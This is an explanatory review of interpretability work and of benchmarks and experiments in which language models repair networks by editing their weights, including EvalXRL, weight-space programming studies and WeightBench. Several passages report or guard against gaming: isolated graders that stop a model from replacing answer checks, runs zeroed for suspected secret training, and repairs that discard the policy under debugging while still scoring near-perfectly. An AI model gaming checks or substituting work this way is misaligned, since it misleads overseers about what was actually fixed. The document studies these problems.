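Some of the largest interpretability teams have become less ambitious about complete explanations. In late 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described the Google DeepMind team's move towards practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. This work includes finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words.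 Lindsey cites the decline of written reasoning as one reason for the change, and notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it.

The team has had more success translating internal activity into text than fully explaining a network's mechanisms. One of its tools, the J-lens, reads out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers, before they reach the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards noisy data and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they caution that the result is preliminary. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough yet to be the main defence.

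## Language models as debuggers, and a score for the repair

Researchers have built many tools for explaining policies, but they have rarely measured whether a tool helps anyone repair a policy, and they haven't compared several tools on the same set of planted faults. EvalXRL, a repair benchmark proposed by Rachum and colleagues, would do both, with a language model making the repairs. They published the design in August 2026 and have no results yet. Other researchers have had language models repair policies by rewriting the numbers in their networks, and their experiments already show some of what a repair score would miss.

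### Breaking agents on purpose

EvalXRL starts with an agent that works. The researchers change its training code or environment so that it fails in a known way, then give the broken agent to a coding model. The model also gets the source code, the means to retrain the agent, and a folder of papers, examples and tools for one explanation method, such as saliency maps or distilled decision trees. It can run the method, form a hypothesis about the fault, and test it by rerunning the method with different settings. It then submits a repaired agent, without having to describe the fault.

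A separate program scores the repair, using its own copy of the environment that the coding model can't alter. This prevents the model from cheating by replacing the function that checks its answers. The model also has no internet access, so it can't look up solutions.

Besides the mistyped discount factor, the capped reward and the data centre's change of season, the planned faults include:

| Environment | Planted fault | Expected failure |
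|---|---|---|
| Treasure Grid | A penalty for every step | The agent hovers near small treasures |
| Treasure Grid | The large treasure is worth 1.5 instead of 10 | The agent settles for small treasures |
| Data-centre cooling | A sensor reads 5°C too high | The agent reacts to the wrong temperature |
| Data-centre cooling | The agent can exploit a reward for low energy use at each instant | It keeps switching settings and breaks the temperature limits over time |
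| Traffic lights | The agent trained on quiet traffic and now faces rush hour | It controls the junctions badly, with no bug in the code |
| Traffic lights | The agent can exploit a reward for cars passing each second | It keeps switching the lights while the queues grow |

A planted fault doesn't always cause a failure. On the simple version of the treasure grid, where an episode ends at the first treasure, cutting the large treasure to 1.5 wouldn't change the agent's best choice. Discounted to the start, the large treasure would still be worth 1.5 × 0.99⁵, or about 1.43, compared with 1 for the small one. The fault matters only if the agent can do better by staying near small treasures, so the researchers need to check that each broken agent does worse than the sound one.

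### The repair score

As a formula, the repair score is:

score = (after − broken) ÷ (clean − broken)

Here "broken" is the agent's performance before the repair, "after" is its performance after the repair, and "clean" is the performance of the same agent without the fault. Rachum and colleagues limit the score to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the broken agent earns 20 and the clean one earns 100. If the coding model repairs the agent with the help of an explanation method and the agent then earns 80, the score is (80 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) = 0.75.

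In the no-method baseline, the coding model has only the code, the weights and the environment. If it scores 0.60 that way, the explanation adds 0.15. At the other end is an upper control, the "cheat oracle", in which the model receives a description of the fault in ordinary language. With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

| What the coding model receives | Performance after repair | Score | Difference from unaided |
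|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68 | 0.60 | |
| A useful explanation | 80 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| A description of the fault | 92 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| A misleading explanation | 10 | 0 | −0.60 |

In this example, the useful explanation provides half the benefit of knowing the fault outright. The last row shows a drawback of the lower limit, because a repair that left the agent worse than before gets the same score as one that changed nothing. Rachum and colleagues will therefore also report the score without limits, which here is −0.125.

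The plan is to make at least six attempts for each combination of fault and method, and to set the final number after a pilot. Six may be too few. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across attempts, the difference between two averages of six has a standard error of about 0.12, so an improvement of 0.15 could easily be due to chance.

### Can an explanation make a repair worse?

The first of the design's three hypotheses is that different explanation methods will help with different faults, which would make a single ranking of the methods meaningless. The second is that even the cheat oracle won't always lead to a perfect repair, because knowing what is wrong can be easier than fixing it.

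Third, Rachum and colleagues predict that, for at least one fault, some explanation method will lead to significantly worse repairs than no method at all. They expect this to happen when an explanation includes something true that isn't the cause of the failure, and the coding model works on that instead. Nine faults and four methods would give 36 comparisons, and about two would look harmful by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold, so the researchers plan a statistical correction.

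Related tests make the prediction plausible. In an auditing game, researchers train a language model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, runs these games on a larger scale with AI investigators. Rachum and colleagues report that AuditBench found a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that tools that score well when tested alone often fail to help an investigator that uses them. In Pando, a similar benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, most methods that look inside the model did no better than questioning it with the same budget. In an earlier test, ALMANACS, a language model predicted another model's behaviour, and no explanation method made its predictions better than they were without an explanation.

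These tests concern language models, and their investigators had to identify or predict behaviour, not repair it. The results are a good reason to compare every method with a serious unaided attempt by a coding model, though they don't show that explanations will fail in EvalXRL.

### Planted faults, memory and human readers

Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that their faults are simpler than real ones. Deployed systems also have corrupted data, mismatched software versions and faults that depend on the details of one project. A method that does well on nine planted faults might be useless for these problems.

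Planted faults may also be too easy to find. A coding model that can read the source might notice a discount factor of 0.3 without looking at the agent's behaviour. If it then scores 0.95 without an explanation, an explanation can add at most 0.05. The change of season and the rush hour are probably better tests, since they leave no suspicious line in the code.

The coding model may also have seen the faults before, because its training data probably includes common reinforcement-learning bugs and papers about them. Rachum and colleagues cite work by Haklay and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 recited from memory exactly which components of a well-known language model perform a particular task. A model could therefore appear to discover an answer with an interpretability tool when it already knew it. Rachum and colleagues plan to check for this by asking the coding model to name each bug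 from a description alone, and by adding new combinations of faults.

The coding model's results may not apply to people. Rachum and colleagues suggest comparing them with interviews of about 12 programmers. They expect that a method that fails with a language model probably won't help a person, because the model reads explanations literally. This seems doubtful for videos. People did best with a video in the Ms. Pac-Man goal test, but a coding model that works mainly with text might get little from the same clip. Rachum and colleagues also note that better instructions could raise a method's score without any change to the method.

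### Repairing a stuck car

EvalXRL's coding model can retrain the agent or change its code. It could also edit the weights, which once seemed impractical because nobody could read them. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reports that a language model, GPT-6 Astra, can inspect a network's weights and write better ones without any training. The paper calls this weight-space programming.

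One of their experiments repaired a policy that controlled a car in Kinetix, a simulated physics environment. The car has to back up to build speed, then jump over a red strip to reach a blue box. The policy, a network of 171,664 weights trained with PPO, drove into a ramp and stalled. It failed in all 256 episodes before the repair.

Astra received the weights as printed rows of numbers and a recording of one failure. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that this was one of only three experiments in which Astra worked from the raw numbers without writing programs or running the network. In a single reply, Astra changed about 6,000 weights, or 3.5 percent of the total. The edited policy backed the car up, jumped the strip and succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

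The edit added a separate path through a few units in each layer of the network. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), which replicates the study with another model, reports that this path switches off once the car has cleared the ramp, and the original network then controls the car. The repair is therefore closer to a bypass than to a correction of what the network had learned wrongly. It also leaves the training process unchanged, so a new policy trained the same way could get stuck again.

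### What the experiments establish

In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) sorts the eight experiments by the strength of their evidence. He counts the car among the well-measured results, but notes that it is "one task and one edit". The 1,024 episodes show that this edit works reliably on this task, but not how often Astra would find such an edit or whether it could repair other policies.

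Maier also considers the repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, well measured. The model often repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Astra analysed it with Python and ran it on a limited number of practice problems, then changed 0.016 percent of its weights. Its score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent, and the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93 to 33 percent. The same approach barely changed the score of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself in this way. This supports the researchers' view that the edit removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical ability.

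Maier is more sceptical of the claims about reading networks. Astra named the right game for four networks, but the inputs were labelled by role, such as the player or an obstacle, which revealed a lot about the game. In all three pairs of language models, it identified the one that flattered users, but only after it could see which words the models attended to, and guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Astra also wrote strong game-playing networks from scratch. Maier treats their scores as solid evidence that it can turn an algorithm into weights, which doesn't require understanding trained weights.

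Maier also objects that the study didn't compare the Qwen repair with ways of stopping loops that need fewer resources. Others soon made such comparisons. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reports that a standard optimisation method does the same job in minutes and changes an eighth as many weights. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that Astra's edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering. This technique pushes a network's activations in a chosen direction, and researchers had already used it on mazes and Sokoban. These comparisons suggest that Astra was skilfully applying known methods rather than reading weights in a new way, though they don't make the repair less effective.

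In Kundu's replication, Claude Opus 5.5 raised the same Qwen model's score from 6.7 to between 51.4 and 58.1 percent, depending on how many practice runs it could use. Astra had removed a direction associated with looping from two internal layers, whereas Claude only changed how the model chose its output, for instance by making word choice more random and adjusting the probability of the word "Wait". The extra randomness alone raised the score to about 21 percent. Since two quite different edits achieved similar results, a successful repair doesn't prove that the explanation behind it is right or the only one.

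### A high score for a replacement

Kundu also tested single-reply repairs of two game-playing policies. The first policy played Mountain Car, where the goal is to reach a flag on the hill to the right. He trained it with an extra reward for moving right at each step, and it learned to always push right and never reached the flag in 1,024 episodes. Claude received the weights, the game's code and one recorded failure, and tried five separate times to repair the policy. All five edited policies reached the flag in at least 99.9 percent of episodes.

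Claude correctly explained that the network always pushed right and that the engine was too weak to climb the hill directly. It didn't identify the faulty reward, which it couldn't have known about from the information it was given. As with the short-sighted agent on the treasure grid, reading the policy showed how the agent behaved but not what in its training had caused that behavior.

Each edit turned one unit of the network into a detector for the direction of motion:

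u = tanh(1000v)

Here v is the car's velocity. The unit outputs almost exactly 1 at v = 0.01 and almost exactly −1 at v = −0.01. The edit connects this unit to the output so strongly that the car always pushes in the direction it is already moving. In four of the five attempts, Claude disconnected the rest of the trained network. Kundu calls these edits "grafted controllers, not repairs", because Claude wrote a textbook strategy into the network instead of correcting the one the network had learned.

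The second policy, for Lunar Lander, hovered until time ran out. Claude replaced it with a well-known hand-written controller that it remembered. The best edit landed the spacecraft between the flags 85.6 percent of the time, up from zero, and raised the average return from −119 to 249.5. A policy that Kundu trained normally averaged 266.1, on a smaller set of episodes. The repair score would be about:

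(249.5 + 119) ÷ (266.1 + 119) = 0.96

This is nearly perfect, although Claude had thrown away the policy it was supposed to debug. A coding model in EvalXRL could do the same by writing down the right move for each of the 36 squares in the treasure grid, and it would score 1 whatever explanation it received. The no-method baseline would then also be 1, so the explanation wouldn't get undue credit, but the benchmark couldn't distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

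The score can't be computed for Mountain Car. Even ordinary training failed to produce a policy that reached the flag, so the clean and broken agents both average −200 and the formula divides by zero. The score requires a sound agent for comparison, which researchers have when they plant the fault but developers often lack when they are trying to fix a policy that has never worked.

### Sixty-five rows in a robot's vocabulary

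Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) made a more precise repair, which kept the policy's learned skills. In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, they used Astra to debug π₀.₅, which is from the same family as π₀, the policy that Agentic-Teacher repaired. Like π₀, π₀.₅ controls a simulated robot arm and learned from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning.

The policy could turn on a stove when given the usual instruction, but the wording "activate the cooking appliances heat source" led it to pick up a plate instead. Astra could inspect the weights, run calculations on them and request up to 50 batches of simulated tests, but it could not train the policy or see the instructions reserved for the final test.

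The policy stores a row of 2,048 numbers for each token it can read, and the rest of the network uses that row as the token's meaning. Astra moved the rows for unfamiliar words towards those for words the policy already handled well:

E′ = (1 − α)E + αT

E is the original row, T is the row for the familiar word (or an average of several), and α sets how far the new row moves from E toward T. With α at 1, the policy would treat "cooker" exactly like "stove", and with α at 0.5 the new row would be halfway between the two rows.

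The best of three independent sessions changed 65 rows, less than 0.004 percent of the policy's numbers. On 765 held-out instructions, success rose from 86.3 to 92.0 percent. The edit repaired 48 failures and caused four regressions, where the policy failed at something it had previously done correctly. The other two sessions changed 18 and 20 rows and raised success to 89.4 and 88.0 percent.

All 52 changes in outcome occurred among the 335 instructions that contained an edited token, where success rose from 74.3 to 87.5 percent. The edit can't affect the policy's responses to the other 430 instructions, because the policy reads only the rows for the tokens in its instruction. Retraining, by contrast, could change those responses.

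Zhang and colleagues also moved the same rows equally far in random directions, and success fell slightly, to 85.2 percent, which shows that the direction of the edit mattered. When they replaced each row with the familiar word's row, success was 90.5 percent, not significantly different from Astra's more careful blend. Most of the benefit therefore came from finding the right pairs of words. A person might have been able to list those pairs, or to reword the instructions before the robot read them, but the study didn't test either.

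### When the editor keeps nothing

Zhang and colleagues ran 13 further sessions on other problems, such as unfamiliar camera angles, objects in new positions and recovery from mistakes. Astra kept no edit in 12 of them. The one edit it kept raised success from 48.0 to 48.7 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

In one of these sessions, an explanation fit the failures but was wrong. The robot opened or closed its gripper at least six times in 141 of 178 failed attempts, which suggested that it was getting stuck in a loop. Astra found that failed attempts didn't have more of these changes per step than successful ones. They had more in total because they lasted longer. In another test, an edit made the robot reopen its gripper more often after grasping nothing, as intended, but successes fell from 213 to 208 out of 352. A debugger who stopped at the first pattern, or checked only the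 edit's immediate effect, would have wrongly reported a repair.

Astra's decisions to discard edits weren't always right. One rejected edit failed a check for side effects during the session but later raised success on held-out tests from 334 to 359 out of 700. The 12 discarded edits are evidence of caution, but they don't measure how well Astra can tell a good edit from a bad one.

Coelho and Solowjow (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, had more success with physical mistakes. Their editor, Claude Opus 5.5, worked on versions of π₀.₅ that controlled two simulated arms. It looked for a pattern of activity that marked a particular failure, such as the gripper hovering above a bell. It then rewired two almost unused units so that this pattern would trigger a small corrective movement, such as lowering the gripper. Three of five repairs clearly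 worked on new scenes:

| Repair | Success before | Success after | Failures repaired | Regressions | Regressions as a share of earlier successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions (best session) | 86.3% | 92.0% | 48 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Hitting a block with a hammer | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 | 13 | 11.5% |
| Pressing a bell | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Putting objects in a basket | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 | 37 | 10.8% |

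The basket repair had the largest net gain. It fixed 121 attempts that used to fail, but it also broke 37 that used to succeed, or about one in nine. A developer who saw only the two success rates wouldn't know this. For a robot that already works in a factory, the new failures might matter more than the new successes.

Coelho and Solowjow reversed each working edit to test whether it worked for the intended reason. The reversed bell edit raised the gripper instead of lowering it. In the first 100 test scenes, hovering failures rose from 4 to 19 and successes fell from 91 to 64. The increase in hovering is strong evidence for their explanation, which correctly predicted that reversing the edit would make the fault worse.

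These robots, like Zhang and colleagues', had learned from demonstrations and worked only in simulation. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) used a policy trained by PPO and a real tractor. The policy, a network of 253 weights, had learned to steer a simulated tractor whose steering responded faster than the real one's. Without feedback, Claude Fable repaired it only occasionally. With 25 simulated evaluations, both Fable and Astra produced a working controller in a single session, though one of them replaced the trained network instead of editing it. The controllers then steered the real tractor without human intervention, about as accurately as a standard method. Ordinary training produced a more accurate controller but needed far more simulation.

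### What WeightBench penalises

Individual successes don't show how reliable this kind of repair is. WeightBench, introduced by Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tests language models on 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing, writing or compressing networks, or recognising that a requested edit is impossible. Unlike EvalXRL, it subtracts points for damage to abilities outside the task:

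S = G × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c)

G is the share of the possible improvement that a repair achieves, much like the EvalXRL score, and D is the drop in performance on other tests. The last two terms are small penalties based on the shares of the allowed weight changes (u) and test runs (c) that the repair uses. If a repair achieves 0.75 of the possible improvement but lowers performance on other tests by 10 percentage points, that drop cuts the score by a fifth, to 0.60. If the repair also uses all the allowed weight changes and test runs, the score falls to 0.49.

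The table shows average scores for repairs and for recognising impossible edits.

| Language model | Repairing networks | Recognising impossible edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.300 | 0.491 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.381 | 0.500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.404 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.187 | 0.181 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.571 | 0.260 |

GPT-6.1-sol's repair score covers only nine of the 13 tasks. The model didn't attempt the other four, which involve stopping a language model from repeating itself. Opus scored above zero on three of those four, Sonnet on one, and Haiku and DeepSeek on none. If GPT-6.1-sol had failed all four, its average would have been 0.395, about the same as Opus's.

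All the scores are lower bounds. If their software detects possible cheating, such as secretly training the network, Marasini and colleagues give the run zero until a person has reviewed it. Nobody had reviewed any of these runs, so 11 of Opus's 77 runs across the whole benchmark were scored zero for this reason. The comparison with an ideal repair is also strict in places, because half of the reference solutions use information that the language models didn't have. The published results don't include Astra, which made the car and instruction repairs.

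Even so, repair looks harder than reading. Opus scored 0.744 at reading networks and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) found a wider gap between reading and repair with a midsize open model and small policies for repeated games. The model worked out a network's complete strategy in 62 of 66 replies. When Crayton altered a network's output in one place, the model repaired it in only four of 18 cases. It typically corrected only one of the two numbers that needed changing.

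Faults that researchers plant directly in the weights can also be easier to find than natural ones. *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) points out that rescaling a row of weights and rounding the result can leave a detectable pattern, as saving a photograph twice as a JPEG can. A language model could then find the fault from the pattern without analyzing what the weights do. EvalXRL largely avoids this problem because it plants faults in the training code or the environment.

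The Claude models' most worrying results are on impossible edits. A good debugger would refuse tasks that require knowledge the network never learned and attempt those that are difficult but possible. The models were given both kinds, and all three scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on every task, which Marasini and colleagues consider essentially guessing.

Astra was more cautious in the robot sessions, but it had different evidence there. It could try each edit on practice tasks and discard it if it didn't help, whereas the WeightBench models had to judge mainly from the weights whether a repair was possible. Until language models get better at making that judgment, a developer would be wise to give them a budget for practice runs and deny them access to the final test.
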